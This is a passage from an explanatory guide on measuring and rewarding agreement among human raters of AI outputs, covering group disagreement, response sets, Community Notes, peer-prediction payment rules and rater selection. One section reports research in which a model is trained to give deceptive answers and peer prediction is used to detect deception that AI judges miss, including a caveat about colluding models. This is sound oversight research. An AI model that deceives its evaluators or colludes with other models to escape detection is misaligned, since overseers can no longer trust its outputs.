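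Experts who are right 95% of the time would make the study much smaller. The expected difference would be nine points, so about 360 items would be enough. The experts would need to rate only the disputed items, about 137 of them, which would take less than 14 hours at six minutes each. Giving the two groups separate samples of items would take more work. With the 70% reference group, each sample would need about 2,350 items, and the reference group would have to rate all of them.

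These calculations assume that ratings are independent, but one person's ratings tend to rise and fall together. If each rater handles 40 items and the differences on any two of them have a correlation of just 0.02, the required number increases by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78, to about 3,300. With ten items per rater, it would be about 2,200. Hiring more raters and giving each fewer items therefore lowers the required number. When calculating the confidence interval, the evaluator should resample whole raters as well as items.

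If the reference group sides with the old guidelines, the new ones may be worse, or they may have corrected a mistake that the reference group still makes. The evaluator can't tell which from the counts, so someone with better knowledge or sources should examine a random sample of the disputed items.

To test an AI tool, an evaluator should have raters record their own answers before seeing the tool's, then check which answers they change. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for guessing speakers' attributes from what they say, showed annotators a model's answers in this order. A separate group should also review their answers without the tool, because people sometimes correct themselves unprompted. The evaluator should also plant a few wrong answers in the tool's output, on items where the truth is certain, and count how many the raters accept.

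## Disagreement between groups that is not error

Counting how often a reference group sides with the old or the new guidelines makes sense only if one side of each dispute is right. The earlier accuracy calculations also require every item to have one correct rating, but many items do not. Two people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive even when both have read it carefully and understood it the same way.

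Raters sometimes disagree because the question is ambiguous. Suppose they must decide whether the comment "You're killing it" is hostile, without seeing what it replies to. The comment is praise under a dance video but an accusation under a photo of a starving dog. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes this kind of missing context from vagueness, where a task relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Extra context or a better definition should increase agreement, as Nakamura and colleagues' rewritten instructions did.

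Other items have several acceptable answers. If raters must choose one topic for a news story about a vaccine trial, "health" and "science" are both reasonable, and a rater who picks one may have no objection to the other. Letting raters mark every acceptable topic would help here, but giving them more context wouldn't.

People also differ in their values and experience. A joke about a religion may hurt a believer and amuse someone else, even when each knows how the other feels. Clearer wording won't remove this difference unless it changes what raters are asked to judge.

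### Two defensible standards

Suppose a team asks two groups to flag offensive comments. Everyone in group X flags comments that contain a personal insult, and everyone in group Y flags comments that contain swearing. Of 100 comments, 30 contain both, 20 contain only an insult, 20 contain only swearing, and 30 contain neither. Each group flags 50 comments, and no rater departs from the group's standard.

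The groups agree on 60 comments, and chance alone would produce agreement on 50. The usual measures give:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement within each group | 1 |
| Cross-group agreement (cross-kappa) | 0.20 |
| Normalised cross-group agreement | 0.20 |
| Accuracy of each group, assuming independent errors and equal skill | 72% |
| X's score against the majority of three X raters and two Y raters | 100% |
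| Y's score against the same majority | 60% |

The 72% accuracy is meaningless because no rater made a mistake. Scores measured against the majority depend only on who is on the panel, and adding two Y raters would reverse them.

The cross-kappa of 0.20 shows that a comment's label depends heavily on which group rates it. This is not evidence that either group rated badly, because each applied a reasonable standard without error.

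The team could learn more by asking both groups the narrower questions of whether each comment insults someone and whether it contains swearing. The groups would then agree on all 100 comments, which would show that they read the comments the same way and differ only about what counts as offensive. If the team's policy banned only swearing, group X would have made 40 mistakes. The same rating can be an error or a legitimate opinion, depending on what the team wanted to know.

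### The group association index

Real groups are never unanimous, so a researcher has to look for a common standard among a lot of noise. *GRASP* does this by comparing how far a group's members agree with one another and how far they agree with everyone else:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. An index below 1 means they agree more with outsiders, possibly because the group contains subgroups with different views. In the thought experiment, the index is 5 for both groups. The Kuala Lumpur raters' judgements of contentment followed the same pattern, with high agreement among themselves and none with raters outside the city.

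To check that an index is not due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times and recalculate the index each time. They call the index significant if few of the shuffles produce a value as extreme.

They tried this on 350 conversations in which people had deliberately tested a chatbot's limits. All 104 raters, who lived in the United States, judged every conversation for 16 kinds of safety problem, and a conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who found any of them. Age and gender alone had no significant effect, but some combinations of race and gender did:

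| Group | Raters | Within the group | With everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Only the index for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. *GRASP* attributes their cohesion to a tendency to answer "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". That explanation is incomplete, because the measure of agreement already corrects for how often a group uses each answer.

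A group can also have a high index because its raters are more consistent than those in other groups, even if its views are no different. Suppose groups X and Y give every item the same average rating, but X's raters are less erratic. Agreement is 0.36 within X, 0.16 within Y, and √(0.36 × 0.16) = 0.24 between them. X's index is then 0.36 / 0.24 = 1.5, and Y's is 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67.

Normalised cross-group agreement avoids this problem because it accounts for the noise in both groups. It equals 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two groups' indices, which is 1 in this example. For the Latine women in the table, it would be about 0.99 if agreement among everyone else were about 0.17, a typical figure for the broader groups. Their high index would then reflect consistency. The same calculation gives about 0.90 for the White men, which leaves room for a modest difference in outlook,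 though nine people are too few to be sure.

A larger study, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), analysed ratings of 1,000 images that AI models had made from adversarial prompts. Its 637 raters were spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The index was 1.12 for Black raters overall, but 1.39 for those aged 18 to 27, 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43, and 1.06 for older raters. A team that balanced its raters by ethnicity but hired only older people could have missed most of this difference.

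Even so, group membership explains little of the disagreement. According to *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), an earlier analysis from the project, Black raters agreed with one another at 0.257 and with everyone else at 0.230. If ethnicity were the main source of disagreement, the first figure would be far higher. Most of the disagreement was within groups. Overall agreement was only 0.24, partly because the team had favoured images that earlier raters disagreed about.

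### Predicting another group's answer

The groups in the thought experiment could predict each other's answers perfectly if each knew the other's standard. Vicarious rating tests this ability by asking raters how members of another group would answer. If raters disagree with another group but predict its answers correctly, they have probably read the items carefully and understood them. Wrong predictions are harder to interpret, because the raters may have misread the items or misjudged the other group.

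Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, surveyed 753 Americans, split fairly evenly between Democrats, Republicans and Independents. The raters judged whether about 2,300 YouTube comments on cable news videos were offensive, first for themselves and then as they thought the other groups would. One comment called for Donald Trump and others involved in the attack on the US Capitol to go to prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to agree, but Independents didn't.

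Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed the same dataset with cross-group agreement. The last column below, calculated from their figures, corrects for noise among the predictors and among the people they were predicting:

| Who predicted whom | Agreement with that group's own ratings | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.140 | 0.82 |
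| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.183 | 0.93 |
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.127 | 0.82 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.163 | 1.01 |
| Democrats predicting Independents | 0.145 | 0.84 |
| Republicans predicting Independents | 0.171 | 1.00 |

The low figures in the middle column come mostly from noise. Independents were the best predictors of both parties. It is less clear which group was worst. Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that it was the Republicans, but these figures suggest it was the Democrats.

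The predictions may not have added much to the raters' own opinions, though. Democrats' ratings agreed with everyone else's personal ratings at 0.148, slightly better than Republicans did when predicting Democrats. This baseline was 0.154 for Republicans and 0.178 for Independents. Only the Independents' predictions clearly beat the baseline for Democrats, and they barely beat the one for Republicans.

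Pandita and colleagues suggest that a team with a small budget could hire slightly more Independents, since they represent the other groups best. They warn against this where comments may contain coded insults that only the targeted group recognises. Raters outside that group can't predict offence at insults they haven't noticed.

Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful they thought other people would find it. A randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater with probability 0.57 on the first question and 0.53 on the second, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The gap between women and men also narrowed, from 0.55 to 0.52. If a form asks only whether an image is harmful, each rater has to decide which of these questions to answer, and some of the disagreement may come from that choice.

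### Marking every acceptable answer

Most rating forms make people choose one answer even when they think two would be reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and show that it can distort the choice of an AI judge. They recommend instead collecting a "response set" of every answer a rater considers reasonable.

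The two cases below, the first adapted from their paper, show what a single choice conceals. Raters judge whether a comment is toxic, and those who accept both answers toss a coin when they have to choose:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 20% | 35% |
| Accept only "not toxic" | 50% | 65% |
| Accept both | 30% | 0% |
| Choose "toxic" when forced to choose | 35% | 35% |
| Consider "toxic" reasonable | 50% | 35% |

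A cautious website might hide any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. But when raters must pick one answer even if they find both reasonable, their choices can be identical for a comment that meets this threshold and one that doesn't. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of acceptable answers are consistent with the same forced choices, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when more than one answer is acceptable.

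AI judges and people may also choose differently when more than one answer fits. In the first case, a judge that accepts the same answers as people but always chooses "toxic" when both labels fit will choose it 50% of the time. It will seem less human than a judge that chooses it 35% of the time, even if it would make the right decisions for the cautious website. Two groups of people who accept exactly the same answers can have low cross-group agreement for the same reason.

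The experiments used eight AI models, all now old, and 11 rating tasks. Each model answered every item ten times in each of two formats, forced choice and response set. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so the team simulated people's response sets. It varied the chance that someone who had chosen the negative answer, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. The team could estimate this chance directly for the AI models, because they had answered in both formats. When the task was to judge whether summaries were fluent, the chance ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

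On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh of eight when the researchers compared forced choices, but Mistral Small ranked first when they compared response sets. Claude was 30% worse than Mistral at matching people's decisions about which comments to filter out.

The team simulated the human response sets, so these results show how badly forced choices could mislead a researcher, but not how often they do. The effect also depends on the method of comparison. One measure that compared the full spread of people's forced choices with the judge's did almost as well as response sets until the simulated chance reached 20% to 30%. Measures that compared only the most common answers did worse even when that chance was low.

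Fixing this can take little extra work. The researchers had both forced choices and response sets for only 100 items, and used them to correct the forced choices on the rest. The judges they picked this way were nearly as good as those they would have picked with complete response sets. A form can also include a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Response sets take raters more effort, but even with a small sample, a team could tell whether its raters are disagreeing or just breaking ties differently.

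### Community Notes

Agreement between groups with different values is harder to get, and for some purposes that makes it more useful. On X (formerly Twitter), users can write Community Notes that correct posts or add context. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the original method in *Birdwatch*, the system's first name. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and a model predicts each rating as

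overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model assigns each rater and each note a number for viewpoint based on who liked which notes, without any data on the raters' politics. It then adjusts all the numbers together to fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on a note's score than on the viewpoint numbers, so the fit attributes approval to viewpoint where possible. Under the original rule, a note needed a score of about 0.40 to appear.

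As a simplified example, ignore the penalty and suppose that the overall average is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and half the site has a viewpoint of −1 and half of +1. The note's score is then the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.3:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters from each camp | 90 and 10 | 50 and 50 |
| Found helpful by | 100% and 0% | 80% and 80% |
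| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| Note's score | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Note A is more popular with its raters, but only Note B appears.

The method can favour accurate notes because opposed camps are unlikely to share a partisan error. Suppose a false note that flatters one side convinces 80% of that side and 10% of the other, while a true, uncontroversial note convinces 80% of both. Two raters from the flattered side will both approve each note 64% of the time, so their agreement is no help in telling the notes apart. If one rater comes from each side, both will approve the true note 64% of the time, but the false one only 8% of the time. The method would still favour a false note that appeals to both camps.

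The notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least on Covid-19 vaccines. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024, *JAMA*) checked 205 notes on the subject and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate.

Critics object that the system leaves out many true notes because they are divisive. If a true note convinces 90% of one camp and 20% of the other, it scores 0.25 in the example, the same as a false note with the same ratings. *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections for which users had proposed accurate notes, and found that X had not shown the notes on 209 of them (74%).

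The campaign group chose the posts and decided which notes were accurate, so 74% isn't the rate for the whole site. But its finding is compatible with Allen and colleagues' result. Nearly all the notes a system shows can be accurate even if it withholds most of the accurate notes on a divisive subject. That may be acceptable when notes are shown to everyone on the platform's behalf. It would be a bad way to build an answer key, because the missing answers would be concentrated on the questions that divide people.

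### When a decision needs one label

Researchers who want to keep disagreement in their data argue that a single label hides too much. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had 40 people judge the safety of each of 990 chatbot conversations. On about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes. If only three of the 40 had rated an evenly split conversation, all three would have agreed nearly a quarter of the time, and a hard case would have looked obvious.

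A majority label can also leave out a group's judgement entirely. If 10% of raters belong to a minority that a comment insults, and only they recognise the insult, the majority vote will be "harmless" however many people the team asks. Rastogi and colleagues argue for pluralistic alignment, which means building AI systems that understand diverse and conflicting values and that people can steer towards those values.

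A filter must either show an image or hide it, so a team that keeps every rating still has to decide how many objections are enough and whether some people's objections should count for more. No measure of agreement can determine which threshold is right, but keeping the ratings lets different users make these choices differently. A children's website could hide anything that 10% of any group finds harmful, while an archive of war photography could require a large majority before hiding an image.

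Another way to get one label is to write a policy and train people to apply it. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that when five expert raters judged AI-generated images, an average of 4.09 of them gave the same rating. If each rater had chosen "safe" or "unsafe" by tossing a coin, the average would be 3.4. A rating that departs from the policy is an error, and the company can correct it. But the experts' agreement can't reveal a harm that the policy leaves out. Finding such harms takes untrained people from varied backgrounds, which is expensive. Rastogi and colleagues paid each participant $22.50, or more than $14,000 for the 637 people in their main analysis.

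Some disagreement also comes from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues repeated their task four months later, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Each rater gave about 10,000 answers per round on average, so ten reversals could be slips or changes of mind, but 3,199 are hard to explain as a considered point of view. Both this paper and *GRASP* acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to tell valuable disagreement from the bad kind.

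Secretly repeating some items is a fair test of carelessness because it compares each rater only with themselves. Comparing raters with one another is riskier. Pandita and colleagues removed 25 raters who had low scores on a quality measure, and nearly every agreement figure rose. This didn't surprise them, because raters score higher on the measure when they agree with others. People who click at random will therefore get low scores, but the only rater who recognises a coded insult may get one too.

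## Paying or selecting raters for agreement

Pandita and colleagues dropped their low-scoring raters after collecting the data, so nobody could change an answer to avoid being dropped. Raters who work for a company for months can adapt, and if their bonuses, contracts or training depend on agreement, some will start giving the answer they expect others to give. Agreement then rises even though nobody is reading the items more carefully, which makes it a worse measure of rating quality than it was when the company only observed it.

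### What a matching bonus rewards

Suppose raters say whether AI answers are good, and a company pays $1 whenever a rater's verdict matches that of an unseen second rater. Half the answers are good. Honest raters say "yes" to 85% of good answers and 45% of poor ones, or 65% of all answers. (The numbers come from an example about product reviews by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*.) If the second rater is honest, the first can expect to earn:

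| First rater's real opinion | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is good | $0.71 | $0.29 |
| The answer is poor | $0.54 | $0.46 |

When most ratings are "good", a rater paid for agreement can expect to earn more by calling a poor answer good, because the second rater will probably call it good too. An honest rater loses more money when a mistake is widely shared. If raters earn $1 for each match and 90% of them think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a rater who knows it isn't can expect 10 cents for the truth and 90 cents for the mistake.

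Two raters who always answer "yes" earn the full $1 every time without reading anything, while two honest raters average 62.5 cents. Neither of the raters who always answer "yes" could earn more by changing strategy alone, so game theorists call this pair of strategies an equilibrium.

### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to make honesty pay when there is no answer key. In the original version, by Miller and colleagues, the company treats each verdict as a forecast of the second rater's verdict:

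1. The first rater says "yes" or "no".
2. The company calculates how likely the second rater is to say "yes", given that report. In the example, this is 71% after a "yes" and 54% after a "no".
3. The second rater answers, and the first rater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that answer.

| First rater says | Second says "yes" | Second says "no" |
|---|---|---|
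| "Yes" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "No" | −0.62 | −0.78 |

The company can add a constant to turn these scores into positive payments. A rater who thinks an answer is poor expects a score of −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for saying "yes". The false "yes" produces an overconfident forecast, which scores very low when the second rater says "no".

The rule requires the company to know how many answers are good and how often raters approve good and poor ones. A company without an answer key may well not know these figures, though it could try to estimate them from past ratings. The rule also requires raters to hold the same beliefs, form their opinions independently given an answer's quality, and expect the second rater to be honest. It doesn't remove the worst strategy, which is for everyone to always say "yes". Everyone then scores −0.34, which is higher than the honest raters' average of −0.63.

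### The Bayesian truth serum

The economist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets the missing figures from the raters. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, an answer's score is

ln(actual share / predicted share)

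where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Answers that are more common than people predicted score above zero. (The full version also pays for accurate predictions.) The surprisingly popular method asks the same two questions to choose an answer to the item, whereas the truth serum uses them to pay each person.

The scoring depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the example, honest raters who consider an answer poor predict that 46% of the others will say "no", and those who consider it good predict 29%. If the answer really is poor, 55% of a large crowd say "no". The geometric mean of the predictions is about 37.5%, so "no" scores ln(0.55/0.375) ≈ 0.38. If the answer is good, only 15% say "no", and "no" scores −0.73.

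A rater who thinks the answer is poor puts the chance that it really is poor at 79%. The rater's expected score is therefore about 0.15 for an honest "no" and −0.19 for a false "yes".

The theory assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, and that the crowd is large enough for one person not to affect the shares. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. A large crowd for every item would also be too expensive for most rating work, although later variants need as few as two people. If everyone answers "yes" and predicts that everyone else will too, they earn nothing, because "yes" is exactly as common as predicted. But if everyone swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, they would score as well as honest raters.

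### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, avoid asking for predictions by using the fact that raters usually judge many items:

reward = agreement on a shared item − agreement expected from other items

Agreement on the shared item is 1 or 0. The company calculates the second term from other items that only one of the two raters judged. If the first rater said "yes" to a share a of their items, and the second to a share b of theirs, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). On average, the reward equals the numerator of Cohen's kappa.

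Two raters who always say "yes" agree on the shared item, so they score 1 for agreement. Each also said "yes" to 100% of the other items, so their expected agreement is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. A single rater who always says "yes" among honest raters also averages zero. If honest raters say "yes" 65% of the time, this rater matches 65% of their verdicts, and the expected agreement is also 65%.

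Honest raters in the example agree on 62.5% of shared items. The expected agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5%, so they earn the difference, 0.08 per item. If raters are right with probability p on both good and poor answers, and a share θ of answers is good, the honest reward is 2(2p − 1)²θ(1 − θ). (The published formula omits the first 2.) The reward shrinks towards zero when nearly all the answers are good, so the company would have to scale up the payments.

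The rule also protects minority opinions. When a rater thinks an answer is poor, "no" has a 46% chance of matching the second rater's verdict, compared with 35% on an unrelated item, while "yes" has a 54% chance, compared with 65%. If we count each verdict's effect on the expected agreement for other items, the rater gains 0.11 by honestly answering "no" and loses 0.11 by falsely answering "yes".

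Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays raters more than honest effort if raters who try do better than chance, all items come from the same mix, and raters don't know who their partners are. Swapping every "yes" and "no" would pay equally well. Their model also assumes that each rater forms only one impression of each item.

### A cheap cue that everyone can see

A rater can see an answer's length before reading it. Suppose every rater says "yes" to the longer half of the answers. They always agree on shared items, and their expected agreement is 50%, so they earn 0.5 per item, more than six times the honest reward. Raters who judged quality perfectly would produce the same pattern of agreement and earn the same amount.

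In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that no payment rule can guarantee that honesty will pay best if it uses only the raters' reports and no prior knowledge of how raters perceive the items. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) acknowledges the same limitation.

Raters also perceive finer distinctions than "yes" or "no". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies raters who form a numerical impression of each essay and approve it if that number is above a cut-off, such as 0.7. Suppose a second rater approves 20% of essays overall, but 45% of those that the first rater places just below the cut-off. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, approving such a borderline essay earns the first rater more than rejecting it, because the second rater is much more likely to approve it than an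 average essay. Raters who respond to this incentive will become more lenient, although nobody changed the standard.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest a simpler scheme in which trusted raters judge a random sample of the items. The company pays the other raters for agreeing with them on that sample and pays a flat rate for everything else. Rating honestly can then be a rater's best strategy whatever the other raters do. They prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted ratings than one that adds any of the applicable peer-prediction rules they knew of. It still depends on the trusted raters not using the same misleading cue.

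### Tests on people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction in an online game with nearly 2,000 players. In each round, players in groups of three or four secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and told a clown which they had. In the first version, honest players could expect $0.91 per round, but if everyone always claimed to have M&M's, each earned $1.50. By the end, about 46% of the groups had settled on always claiming M&M's and about 5% on honesty. Two other versions made giving the same answer unprofitable or unstable, but no group settled on honesty in either. When players received a flat $0.90 and played alone, two thirds told the truth in every round.

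This is good evidence that people exploit such rules when they can see what others have been reporting, as these players could for 20 or 30 rounds. It is weaker evidence in favor of flat pay, because looking at a sweet takes no effort, whereas a rater on flat pay can save time by not reading.

The truth serum did better in Weaver and Prelec's experiments, in which people said which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were fake, so the researchers could count false claims. In the first experiment, with 133 people, the results were:

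| Fake items that people claimed to recognise | No truth serum | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus for recognising items | 20% | 14% |
| 10 cents for each item recognised | 42% | 14% |

The truth serum group recognized about the same share of real items as the group with neither incentive (57% and 58%). The incentives didn't help with plausible fakes. In a second experiment, 54% of people paid according to the truth serum claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because they confused it with "interjection".

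*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such experiments, argues that most tests of the truth serum don't test the scoring, because researchers tell people that honesty will maximise their pay and people may believe it. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments partly answers this objection. Its 27 participants saw their payments after each item but received no explanation, and they claimed fewer fakes as the survey went on. They still claimed 19% overall, compared with 13% in an earlier group that had the explanation.

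The review also describes reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for matching the median answer of a separate reference group. In a trial by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people, the reference group consisted of forecasters with strong track records. People scored this way were more accurate than people without an accuracy incentive, and nearly as accurate as people paid based on the true outcomes. They may have assumed that the best way to predict skilled forecasters' answers was to look for the truth. The review cautions that a reference group with no special skill might not have the same effect.

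### Scoring AI models without gold labels

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to AI models. Several models answer a question, and a separate, often much smaller model estimates how likely one model's answer is, with and without seeing another's. The score for the answer it sees is

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

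An answer scores well if it helps the small model predict what the others wrote.

The team first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the scores came from a model with only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. The team used correct answers only to measure the results.

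In a separate test, AI judges did worse than random guessing at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it worked better as the gap grew. All the models were old by 2026, so the experiments don't show whether the method can catch deception by today's strongest models.

The theory shows that honesty is an equilibrium if the models and the scorer share the same prior beliefs, or approximately an equilibrium if there are many of them with varied beliefs. It covers a model that deceives on its own, but not models that collude. The training experiment was also a favourable case, because only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive. Simply favouring the majority might have caught it too.

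Honest models can also make the same mistake. In a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while those who say three are unlikely to predict four, so in principle the better-informed answer should be more useful for prediction. But if most models say three, another "three" may help a small model predict their answers more than a "four" would, and the score would reward the shared mistake.

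*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) has each model rank anonymous answers from all the models, including its own. This is closer to voting than to peer prediction, and a preference the models share would directly affect the ranking.

### Dropping raters who disagree

A team can also use agreement to decide which raters to hire or keep. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers partly because they agreed with its own researchers. Removing the raters who agree least with the rest automatically raises average agreement among those who remain, even if they are no more accurate.

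Suppose a pool rates the earlier mix of 80% ordinary items and 20% trick items. Typical raters are right on 90% of ordinary items and 10% of trick items. Careless raters toss a coin, and careful raters are right on 90% of both kinds. The team has also held back a separate group, which works from better sources and is right on 80% of both kinds:

| Raters | Share of pool | Accuracy | Agreement with the pool | Agreement with the held-back group |
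|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 70% | 74% | 74% | 64% |
| Careless | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Careful | 10% | 90% | 67% | 74% |

If the team drops everyone who agrees with the pool less than 70% of the time, it loses both the careless and the careful raters. Agreement between two raters rises from 69% to 82%, and average accuracy rises from 71% to 74%. The usual defence of this practice, that it removes careless people, is therefore partly right, but dropping only the careless raters would have raised accuracy to 76%. On the trick items, accuracy falls from 26% to 10%, because the team has dropped the raters most likely to know the answers.

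Weaver and Prelec provide some evidence for the defence. People with low total scores on the truth serum tended to claim more fake items (a correlation of −0.60). Three people had especially low scores, and one of them claimed to know *The Deli*, a film never released in US cinemas, but not *The Big Lebowski*. Dropping those three would probably have improved the data. However, the truth serum gives higher scores to answers that are more common than expected, so this is weaker support for dropping people who merely disagree with the majority. The researchers could also check the low scorers' answers against items they knew to be fake.

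Without such items, a team can compare the raters it plans to drop with the held-back group. Careless raters will agree with that group no more often than chance, while careful ones will agree with it more often than typical raters do. With 100 shared items, the team could usually tell a rater with 50% agreement from one with 74%, but not one with 64% from one with 74%. To detect the smaller difference, it would need more items or the combined results of several raters who dissent in the same way.

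The comparison works only if the held-back group doesn't share the pool's misconceptions. If it did, the careful raters would again look worse than typical ones, just as newly trained raters can look worse when compared with an untrained group. The team should also avoid using the held-back group's ratings to decide pay or contracts. Once raters earn more for matching that group, they have a reason to guess its answers, and the team will need another group to find out whether the ratings have improved.
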